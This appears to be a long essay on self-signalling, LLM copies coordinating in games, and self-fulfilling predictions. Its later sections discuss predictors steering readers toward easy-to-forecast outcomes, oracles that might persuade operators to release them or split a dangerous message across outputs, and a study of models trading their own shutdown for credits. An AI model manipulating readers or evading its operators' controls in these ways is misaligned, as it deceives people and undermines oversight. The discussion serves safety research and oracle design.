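The models did more than repeat their favourite answers. When any positive number would do, they chose 1 about 6% of the time, but when they had to match, they chose it 79% of the time. Even so, a code on which copies agreed only 72% of the time would be worth less than a clear sentence that carries a penalty of 0.1. Telling the models that they faced an identical copy changed their written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

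In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model, then had each pair play once without communicating. They scored a baseline equilibrium as 0, the best joint result as 1 and the worst as −1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. But in games that required the players to choose different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept choosing the same action. Every model was told about its copy, so these results do not show how much the information helped. Ballestero and colleagues' comparison suggests that it may have helped very little.

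In the two-box example, one agent is already the sender and the other the reader. If two copies also have to decide who writes, the same reasoning may lead both to write or both to wait. To take different roles, they need something that distinguishes them, such as serial numbers or separate coin tosses.

### Models told that they face a copy

Telling a model that it is playing a copy of itself can make it more or less cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot. The models were told either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. In the two-player games, the second claim was false. Changing what the models were told changed their contributions by up to about 4 points a round. Three of the four models tended to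 give less to a supposed copy when their instructions favoured the common good, and more when their instructions favoured selfishness. With reworded instructions and no reminders about the opponent, the average difference never exceeded 1.3 points.

A model can be generous towards a copy of itself without reasoning about a shared decision. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) gave models imaginary credits to pay for their own running costs. They called the other model either a "continuation" or a "fork" and kept the rest of the wording the same. GPT 5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown if this gave its continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a fork. None of the three decision theories can justify that difference, since both words described the same copy.

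Perrault and Wilder then told the models that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, with success measured by average credits. An agent that expects its copies to choose as it does should now favour them. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured its copies, while GPT 5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly tried to get more credits for themselves. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can alter this behaviour dramatically, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

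Before a prisoner's dilemma, Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Without a score, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but never at 100%. The models' written reasoning suggests that many cooperated out of self-interest, because they expected a similar player to make the same choice.

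But most of the models relied on the score even when it was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at 100%. A sender that makes this mistake will use private codes with strangers. In the two-box example, suppose a meaningless score makes the sender 95% sure that the reader is a copy when the true probability is 50%. It will send the bare bit and expect to succeed 97.5% of the time, but it will succeed only 75% of the time. It would do better to send the sentence, even though that lowers its payoff by 0.1.

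## Learning about oneself from one's own message

An agent can also read its own message as it sends it. Unlike a later self, which may have forgotten things, or a copy, which may never have known them, the agent already has all its own information. It can still learn from the message if a fact about the agent affects what it says and introspection does not reveal that fact. The agent then has a reason to choose its words partly for what it will learn about itself from them. Psychologists and economists call this *self-signalling*.

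Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) open *Self-deception as self-signalling* with an incident that one of them saw at a gathering of doctoral students. A student who had little to show for about six years of work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend said she never would, she threw her sherry in his face. Perhaps she believed her announcement, and making it had helped convince her, since she would be unlikely to say it if it were false. Or perhaps she knew that her prospects were poor and could not bring herself to say so.

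To separate these possibilities, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish three kinds of belief. The student's *deep belief* drives what she says and does, her *stated belief* is what she says, and her *experienced belief* determines how she feels afterwards. She attempts self-deception when her stated belief differs from her deep belief, and succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief moves toward her stated belief.

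### The self-signalling model

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec introduced the formal model in 1995. It concerns a trait that matters to a person and influences their actions, but that they cannot observe by introspection, such as generosity or willpower. Let *t* stand for a possible value of the trait and *t*₀ for its true value. The person's self-image is a probability distribution p(*t*), and v(*t*) is how good it would feel to discover that the trait is *t*. After an action or statement *x*, the self-image becomes p(*t* | *x*). The total utility of *x* is then

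u(*x*, *t*₀) + λ × Σ v(*t*) × p(*t* | *x*), summed over all possible values of *t*.

The first term is *outcome utility*, which is what *x* is worth apart from any news it brings. The sum is *diagnostic utility*, the value of the self-image that *x* leaves behind, and λ is the weight the person gives it. (Strictly, diagnostic utility is the change from the old self-image, but the old one is the same whatever the person does, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

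The formula contains *t*₀, which the person does not know. *Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) explains this by dividing the person into two parts. The "hand" that chooses responds to the true trait, while the conscious mind sees only the choice and infers the trait from it, as an outside observer would. In the later paper, the interpreting part tries only to be accurate, while the acting part tries to get the best verdict it can. The same equations could describe one person trying to deceive another.

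Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest why a mind might work this way. Even a very good day's work brings a dissertation only slightly closer to completion, so people need some reward for persisting before they know the result. If the part of the mind that gives the reward had access to the person's feelings and intentions, it would be easy to corrupt, so it works better if it relies on actions. This explanation is plausible but speculative, since their experiment does not test it.

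The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, explain similar behaviour without assuming that the mind is divided at any one time. In their model, today's self wants to keep tomorrow's self confident, because tomorrow's self will be too inclined to give up. People remember what they did better than how they felt, so a past action is like a note whose reason they have forgotten. Tomorrow's self also knows that it tends to forget bad news and allows for this. The model suits diets and long projects, but it less easily explains how people could misread something they did a few minutes ago.

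### Reading oneself with and without suspicion

The model still needs a rule for how the interpreting part gets from *x* to p(*t* | *x*). Under the *face-value* rule, the interpreting part assumes that the person acted for outcome utility alone. Under the *aware* rule (which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec call "rational"), it takes into account that the wish for good news also influenced the choice.

An example of my own shows the difference. Someone is equally likely to have a good or a bad trait and must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether they have the good one. Being sure of the good trait would be worth 3 to them, and being sure of the bad one would be worth 0. A true answer costs nothing, a false one costs 1, and λ is 1. A person with the bad trait then faces these payoffs:

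| How they read their own answer | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| With awareness | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 0 |

People who take their own answer at face value treat "yes" as proof that they have the good trait, because nobody would accept a loss of 1 to lie if they learned nothing from the answer. Everyone therefore says "yes" and is reassured, including the half who have the bad trait.

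With awareness, the person knows that they would have said "yes" either way, so their probability of having the good trait stays at 1/2, which is worth 1.5. They still say "yes", because "no" would be convincing evidence of the bad trait. This is a pooling equilibrium inside one person. The student's announcement may have been like this. Saying that she would finish gave her little reassurance, but saying that she would not finish would have convinced her that she wouldn't.

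This result depends on how the person would interpret "no", an answer they never give. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, suggests attributing such an answer to whoever would lose least by giving it. Here a person with the bad trait would lose 0.5 by saying "no", and a person with the good trait would lose 2.5, so "no" indicates the bad trait.

Awareness does not always make the answer uninformative. If a false answer carries a penalty of 2, a person with the bad trait says "yes" only half the time in equilibrium. "Yes" then raises the probability of the good trait to 2/3, and the benefit of that increase exactly offsets the penalty. But people say "yes" three times in four and "no" once in four, so on average the probability is still 1/2. As Prelec and Bodner point out, people who interpret their own answers with full awareness can never improve their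 self-image on average.

The wish for good news can still change what people do. In Prelec and Bodner's main example, Tom faces a temptation whose strength is the sum of his lasting inclination and the pull of the occasion. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Tom cannot tell how much of the temptation comes from each, and he hopes that his inclination is low.

Suppose that giving in lowers Tom's payoff by 0.5 and that λ is again 1. If he ignored what his choice would reveal, he would give in whenever the temptation was above 0.5, which is 87.5% of the time. If he is aware of his wish for good news, he gives in only when the temptation is above about 0.84, which is 65% of the time. Resisting lowers his estimate of his inclination from 0.5 to 0.28, even though he knows he wants good news, because resisting is easier for people whose inclination really is low.

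If Tom reads himself at face value, he holds out up to about 0.88 but believes he gives in at 0.5. He therefore takes too much credit whenever he resists. On average, he estimates his inclination at 0.40 when it is really 0.50.

Prelec and Bodner also describe the opposite mistake, in which someone who has no wish for good news suspects that they do and finds ulterior motives behind everything good they do. Prelec thinks the face-value rule probably describes people more realistically, but uses the aware rule when considering how they should decide.

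### The cold-water experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they told 38 students that the study was about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in cold water until they could no longer stand it. The researchers then claimed, falsely, that exercise changes people's tolerance of cold and that the change reveals an inborn heart condition. They told some students that a rise in tolerance went with a long life, and told the others that a fall did. After a minute of exercise, all the students put an arm in the water again.

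Most students changed how long they kept an arm in cold water, in the direction they associated with a long life. This could not have helped them, because it cannot alter an inborn condition.

Most of them also denied trying to change the result. Nine admitted it, according to the website Dinámicas Grupales. About 60% of those who denied it believed their heart was healthy, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. This would be expected if the deniers took their behaviour at face value and the others interpreted theirs knowing they had tried to change the result. But 20% of nine people is only about two, so the comparison is weak.

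Later studies used different tasks. *Self-deception requires vagueness*, by Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, describes the error as confusing an intervention with an observation. A high thermostat reading is evidence of a warm room, unless the agent caused it by holding a hot mug of tea against the sensor. In the paper's four dot-tracking experiments, people treated their own interventions as observations when the situation was vague enough to allow it. The cold-water test was also vague, since few people know exactly when a pain becomes unbearable.

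Quattrone and Tversky also had 315 students each read one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, students could see their own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect under both. Prelec and Bodner call this kind of self-signalling "magical". The inference is more justified if the other voters do reason in the same way, as the copies in the previous section did.

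### Paying to confirm a guess

The students in the cold-water experiment gave up only some comfort. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to know whether people would also give up money for false good news. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, which none of the students could read, and asked whether each character looked more "male" or more "female". Students earned two cents for each correct classification, meaning one that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group.

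The students then saw the same characters in a different order. This time, before each character appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female, and then classify it. Each correct guess also earned two cents. In one group, the three students with the most accurate classifications would each win $40; in the other, the three with the most accurate guesses would. Nobody learned their score until the end.

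Suppose a student has guessed "male" and the character looks female. Calling it male lets the student feel that the guess was right, though it doesn't make the guess correct and will probably lose the student two cents. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec counted how often students reversed their original classification to agree with a guess. Some reversals are just changes of mind, so the researchers compared this figure with how often students reversed a classification that had agreed with the guess.

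| Prize for | Reversed to agree with the guess | Reversed to disagree with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

The difference was more than twice as large when the prize depended on the guesses. The bias was statistically significant for 53% of students in the first group and 73% in the second. It also reduced accuracy. The 30 students with the strongest evidence of bias were originally the most accurate, at 66.2%, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second round.

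The model predicts this pattern. Let *a* be the value to a student of a correct guess and *c* the value of a correct classification, each including its apparent effect on the chance of a prize. Even students who are fully aware of their motive and sure deep down that the guess was wrong will confirm it if λ × *a*/2 > *c*. In the earlier example, λ is 1, *a* is 3 and *c* is 1, so they confirm the guess because 1.5 is greater than 1.

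Students also rated their confidence in each classification, which Mijović-Prelec and Prelec used as a rough measure of reassurance. Students with no significant bias confirmed 53% of their guesses, those with a moderate bias 63%, and those with a strong bias 76%. Only the moderate group became more confident after confirming a guess, and the estimated gain in confidence was greatest for students who confirmed about 65% of their guesses.

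A student whose blind guesses seem right three times in four has good reason to be suspicious. The strongly biased students confirmed their guesses quickly but gained no confidence from it, and they tended to lose confidence when they admitted a mistake. They behaved like the aware person who says "yes" only because "no" would be worse. However, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec inferred awareness from the rate of confirmation rather than asking students whether they knew what they were doing. The three groups' average confidence also did not differ significantly.

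A person can also avoid bad news by making their actions less informative. *A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* describes agents that choose how hard to work and learn about their competence and the task's difficulty from noisy signs of progress. They also lose utility whenever their opinion of their competence falls. This gives them a reason to put off working, because they can then blame a poor result on lack of effort.

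The extra pain of bad news matters because good and bad news would otherwise balance out in expectation. Suppose a student is equally likely to be competent or not, and working hard would reveal which. If the student values good and bad news equally, the expected gain in self-image from working is zero, so self-image gives the student no reason to avoid it. If bad news hurts twice as much as good news pleases, working feels worse on average than doing nothing, so the student has a reason to put it off. The model accounts for several features of procrastination, including why it often feels bad, but this doesn't show that people procrastinate to avoid bad news about themselves.

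### Whether anyone is deceiving anyone

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many students believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but unconsciously believed that they had. The philosopher Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, accepts that many students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the unconscious belief. The students wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. This could lead them to hold on longer, or give up sooner, without believing, even unconsciously, that they were doing so on purpose.

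Mele compares them with Ann, who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she became a successful lawyer. She believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Her wish for their love explains her decision even if no part of her believes it does.

Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves intentionally. In his example, a forgetful prankster named Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing this is false but expecting to forget that it is. Weeks later, he reads this false message from his earlier self and believes it. Mele thinks ordinary self-deception is very different, because most self-deceivers have no such plan.

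Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that a bias in how people interpret evidence does not fully explain the cold-water result, because the students produced the evidence themselves. Whatever made them change their times had to register both their natural tolerance and the altered one. They also argue that an ordinary bias would not explain why people get so upset when someone challenges their self-deception, or how an attempt at self-deception can fail.

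This reply shows that something in the students was sensitive to their natural tolerance, but not that it was a belief. A thermostat also responds to a difference between two temperatures, without believing anything. Mele could therefore accept most of the self-signalling model while denying that its acting part has beliefs. The overview *Self-deception* raises a related problem for theories that divide the mind. A deceiving part would need its own goal, a belief that contradicts the message, and knowledge of what the other part already knows. The model's acting part needs something similar, because it must anticipate how the interpreter will react. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* reports that philosophers still disagree about whether self-deception is intentional.

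### Whether it is rational to act for good news

The cold-water students acted to get a sign of something they could not cause. Decision theorists usually discuss such behaviour using two other examples. One is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. But because the money is already in place when you choose, taking both always gives you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box would.

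In the smoking-lesion case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that everyone with it gets cancer and nobody else does. Smoking has a utility of 10 and cancer has a utility of −100. Under the simplest form of evidential decision theory, an agent treats its choice as evidence about whether it has the lesion, so it values smoking at 10 − 80 = −70 and not smoking at −20. It therefore chooses not to smoke, although this does not prevent cancer.

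Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Many people agree with it about smoking but would rather take one box, because one-boxers end up richer. Functional decision theory agrees with them on both problems, at least if the predictor works by running the agent's decision procedure. It treats the two cases differently because the lesion does not run that procedure.

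Defenders of evidential theory have a different reply, which also applied to the warnings that agents wrote on warm days. It is known as the *tickle defence*. If the lesion works through a craving, someone who feels this "tickle" learns nothing more from the choice:

P(lesion | craving, smoke) = P(lesion | craving, don't smoke).

Suppose both probabilities are 0.8. Smoking is now worth −70 and not smoking −80, so evidential theory also recommends smoking. The craving was already evidence of the bad outcome, and refusing the cigarette would not make that outcome any less likely.

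One objection is that a lesion might affect the choice without causing any sensation. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells answered that the lesion would still have to act through the agent's beliefs and desires, which a rational agent can know. Once the agent knows them, the choice again gives it no further evidence about the lesion. But an agent that knows itself this well may also be able to predict its choice. It then risks the problem of the five- and ten-dollar bills, where the value of the option it knows it will reject is undefined.

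David Lewis objected in 1981 that the defence works only for agents with complete self-knowledge, whereas a decision theory should also apply to everyone else. The defence is also less help to anyone who wants evidential theory to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on a feeling that the agent has noticed, the choice is no longer evidence about the money, and evidential theory recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor can tell apart two people who feel exactly the same, the defence does not apply.

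Lewis's objection is especially relevant to self-signalling, because the model assumes a trait that the agent cannot discover by introspection. Prelec gives an example about smoking, based on one by John Monterosso and George Ainslie. An angel has whispered to a smoker either that they will never smoke again after today or that they will smoke forever. The hand that reaches for the cigarette has heard the whisper, but the conscious mind has not. The desire for the cigarette counts for 1 if the smoker is destined to stop and 3 if they are destined to continue, while learning that they will stop counts for 2. A smoker destined to stop therefore refuses the cigarette, since 2 is more than 1, and one destined to continue smokes it, since 3 is more than 2. The choice correctly reveals what the angel whispered, even though the wish for good news helped determine the choice.

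The students in the cold-water experiment had a "tickle", or inner cue, in how much the water hurt. A student who paid attention to the pain would have learned little more from the number of seconds they endured it. Mele suggests that the students' motivation may have drawn their attention away from cues like this one. The self-signalling model builds in this inattention by letting the part of the agent that interprets the action see only the action.

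Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against confusing their model with evidential decision theory. An evidential agent values an act using only its conscious beliefs about what would be true if it acted that way. In the self-signalling model, the true trait also affects the choice directly through u(*x*, *t*₀). Two people with the same self-image can therefore choose differently, which is why they can learn something about themselves from their choices.

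Diagnostic utility can also count in causal decision theory. Holding an arm in cold water may cause someone to feel relieved about their heart, even though it does not improve their heart, and a causal theorist can weigh that relief against the pain. But the relief may also lead them not to see a doctor, and a causal theorist would have to include that drawback too.

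## Predictions that change what they predict

The people who read a prediction can make it true or false. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and bring the bank down. If an engineer warns that a bridge will probably collapse, the council may close and repair it. The student who announced that she would finish her dissertation may have hoped that saying so would help her finish. So a forecaster who wants to be right has to allow for how people will respond, which depends on the forecast itself.

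### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let *f*(*p*) be the event's actual probability once people have heard *p*. The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call such a value of *p* a *fixed point* of *f*.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once it is announced. Suppose the agent at the whiteboard announces how likely its colleague is to take the left drill. The colleague hates being predictable, and takes the left drill if the announced probability is below 50% and the right drill otherwise. Any forecast below 50% then makes the true probability 100%, and any other forecast makes it zero.

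This can happen only because *f* jumps at 50%. If *f* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never make the outcome jump, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees at least one accurate forecast. With two possible outcomes, the curve of *f* cannot start below 0 or end above 1, so it must meet the diagonal line on which *f*(*p*) equals *p*. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes. For example, if the colleague instead takes the left drill with probability 1 − *p*, the agent has one accurate forecast, 50%.

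Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast by some amount always changes the real probability by at most *L* times that amount, where *L* is a constant below 1.

With stronger influence there can be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The probability of a run is

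*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The forecast of 60% is fragile, however. If the newspaper announces 50%, the real probability is 47.6%, and if it corrects its forecast to that figure, the probability falls again. Repeated corrections take it down to 10%. Starting from 70%, they would take it up to 90%. The fixed points at 10% and 90% are *attractive* and the one at 60% is *repulsive*.

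### Why a good score can reward a bad forecast

People who pay for forecasts often use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. One such rule gives a forecast of *p* a loss of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. If the event has a probability of 0.3 whatever anyone says, announcing 0.3 gives the lowest expected loss.

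The guarantee fails when the forecast has an influence. The following example does not come from the literature. Suppose an event's probability is 0.2 + 0.5*p* once a forecaster has announced *p*. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected loss is

(0.2 + 0.5*p*) × (1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.5*p*) × *p*² = 0.2 + 0.1*p*.

The loss is lowest when *p* is 0, so a forecaster that minimises it will announce that the event is impossible, even though it knows the event will then happen one time in five.

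Splitting the expected loss into two parts shows what the forecaster gains. The first part is the squared error, (*p* − *f*(*p*))². The second, *f*(*p*) × (1 − *f*(*p*)), measures how uncertain the event is, and even a perfectly accurate forecaster incurs it.

| Announced probability | Real probability | Squared error | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
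| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

By announcing 0, the forecaster accepts some error in return for an event that is easier to predict. The other common proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so its penalty for false certainty has no limit. The forecaster would not announce 0 under that rule, but its best announcement, about 0.18, would still be lower than the resulting real probability of about 0.29.

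Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, some *f* has only that fixed point, yet another forecast scores better. They also show that if *f* is chosen at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point of this kind is zero. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as the constant in the example being 0.25 instead of 0.2. The expected loss would then be 0.25 for every forecast, so the forecaster would have no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying.

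The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecast has. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, their bound on the error of the best-scoring forecast is

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ *L* × |*p* − ½|,

where *L* again limits how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. In the example, *L* is 0.5 and the bound is 0.25, against an actual error of 0.2. If the probability were 0.36 + 0.1*p*, the accurate forecast would still be 0.4, but the best-scoring one would be 0.3875, which is off by only about 0.011. A forecaster with little influence therefore does little harm by chasing its score.

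With more outcomes, the errors can still be substantial. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear responses to forecasts over five outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them. These forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. They were on average 0.15 away from the fixed point, the nearest honest alternative.

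For two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But every such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that it would be impractical to pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error, which is at least proportional to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small.

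Even an honest forecaster may have to choose between fixed points. In the bank example, forecasting a 10% chance of a run and forecasting a 90% chance score equally well, since both have an expected quadratic loss of 0.09. If forecasts don't have to be accurate, the forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. The run then has a probability of 94.6%, and the expected loss is only 0.054.

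Training can avoid this incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that hold the outcome's probability fixed while they improve the forecast, and only then let the new forecast affect the outcome. In the example with 0.2 + 0.5*p*, a forecaster that starts at 0 finds that the event happens 20% of the time and moves to 0.2. Repeating this takes it to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, approaching 0.4. In the bank example, such a forecaster would end at 10% or 90% depending on where it began, without preferring either. Several standard learning methods reach fixed points in this way under suitable conditions. A prediction market gets close to a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

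### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting machine that is built only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out two of the dangers in the story. People act on the machine's predictions, so stocks rise when it predicts that they will. The machine may also push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. An engineer in the story sees no need for the machine to consider the effect of its answers, because an answer is just what it expects to observe, and the probability of an event given that same event is one.

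The essay *Predictors as Agents* gave an argument for this worry. A company trains a powerful system to predict what a camera in its laboratory will record. The staff read the predictions, so they affect what the camera records. To be accurate, the system has to find a fixed point, meaning a prediction that still comes true after the staff have read it. There will usually be many fixed points, some easier to predict than others, and the system will choose the one on which it scores best.

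In the essay's example, Bob suspects his co-worker Alice of plotting against him and checks what the system predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. The system picks whichever future is easier to forecast. At the extreme, a superhuman system might find a speech that makes everyone who hears it behave disastrously but very predictably.

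The author later added a note withdrawing the argument. If the system gives 70% to fixed point A and 30% to fixed point B, the world produces A 70% of the time and B 30%, as predicted, so training has nothing to correct, even if B would be easier to predict in detail. The system will get better at predicting A without moving towards B. The author now expects such a system to favour whichever fixed points are simple for its learning method. This could still look strange, but the system would not be searching for the best score.

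The original argument and the retraction describe different kinds of training. In the numerical example, a system that learns by trial and error which announcements score well can learn to announce 0, while a system that adjusts its forecasts to match past outcomes will approach 0.4. We therefore can't tell whether a machine will manipulate its readers just from knowing that its only goal is accuracy.

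### Whether the predictor has to recognise itself

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that a predictor would seek out self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its model of the world might include a machine whose forecasts tend to come true without identifying that machine as itself, much as a neuroscience student has to learn about brains by observation despite having one. It also cannot use its own forecast as a premise while still working it out. He offered a prize for a convincing account of how such a machine could still go wrong.

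Commenters replied that training might produce the missing self-knowledge. Learning methods tend to favour compact models, and a predictor that has to represent its own behaviour could save space by reusing the machinery it already predicts with, which comes close to recognising itself. Commenters also argued that if forecasts affect the data that trainers judge them against, training will favour any model that happens to find fixed points. That pressure disappears if the trainers use only data the system could not have influenced and then stop training it.

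A further reply assumes that the predictor has only a very crude self-model. Suppose it believes that the metal box on the desk always makes self-fulfilling forecasts of a certain kind. When somebody asks the predictor a question, it works out what the box would answer, since the box's answer will affect events, and then gives that answer itself. The predictor is in fact the box, so its belief about the box comes true.

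In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a predictor without self-knowledge could still reach fixed points and described several ways this might happen. In one, the predictor believes that some other machine is always right. If that machine's forecast turns out wrong in the predictor's draft of the future, the predictor revises the draft to make the forecast and the outcome agree. Maxwell later conceded that this revision would not always settle, though a self-consistent future would be among the most plausible ones.

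Nested simulations are another route. A predictor simulates a copy of itself that simulates another copy, until the innermost one runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it predicts a world without a forecast, and each copy further out predicts a world in which the previous copy's prediction has been announced. If the event from the numerical example has a probability of 0.2 when nobody makes a forecast, successive layers predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, just as the repeatedly corrected forecaster did. People produce the same sequence in the real world when they repeatedly ask a machine the same question and let it see its earlier answers. Two machines with no information about themselves can also produce it by reading each other's forecasts.

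Self-awareness is therefore not essential, but something inside or outside the machine must revise forecasts in light of their effects. Demski gave an everyday example in the discussion of Maxwell's first essay. Someone often asks a machine what they are going to do, and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the two settle into a fixed point that neither was looking for.

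### An oracle that earns its score when nobody reads it

One proposal for using advanced AI safely is to build an *oracle*, a system that can only answer questions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists the influence of an oracle's answers on events as one of the fundamental problems with this idea. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a remedy that assumes the worst case, in which some possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle and the oracle wants to be released.

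Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. It does best by reporting the expected value of the quantity given that its answer is erased. An erased answer affects nobody, so the usual guarantee of honesty holds again. If the event in the numerical example has a probability of 0.2 when nobody hears a forecast, the oracle will answer 0.2.

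But once people read that answer, the probability becomes 0.3. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for those that people read.

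*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they hope for warnings that prove false because somebody acted on them. For this purpose, a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears the warning is more useful than a self-fulfilling one. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning.

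The counterfactual oracle depends on three conditions. First, the automatic judge must be able to measure the outcome even though nobody has read the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. Second, the oracle must be unable to influence the judge. Third, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove.

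Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. People do read these answers, so the oracle can still make one true by giving it. The design suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Combining several such oracles is risky. Even if five bits are too few for a dangerous message, two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer might produce one together, unless the operators can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

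### Deciding by predicting

An agent may be the reader of its own prediction. Demski's essay *FixDT*, whose ideas he credits largely to Scott Garrabrant and several others, starts with Harry Potter, who can reach his train by walking through a wall only if he believes he can. An ordinary agent with a fixed set of probabilities either happens to have the right belief or doesn't. In fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, the agent starts instead with a map, like *f* above, from each set of probabilities it might adopt to what would be true if it adopted them. Its epistemic rule is to adopt only a fixed point of the map, so that adopting its beliefs doesn't make them false. Its instrumental rule is to adopt the fixed point that leads to the highest expected utility.

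In the bank example, an agent that wants to avoid runs would believe and announce 10%. If the map has a jump, the agent may have no permissible belief, as with the contrary colleague. The essay therefore suggests requiring the map to be continuous.

Actions can then be a kind of prediction. If a robot's motor is wired to start when the robot is confident that it will, the robot decides to start the motor by coming to believe that it will start. *On decision-prediction fixed points* makes the converse point that an agent that models its own thinking well enough to predict its next act has in effect made the decision. The FixDT agent makes the prediction true by adopting it, whereas the self-signalling agent learns about a trait that it already has.

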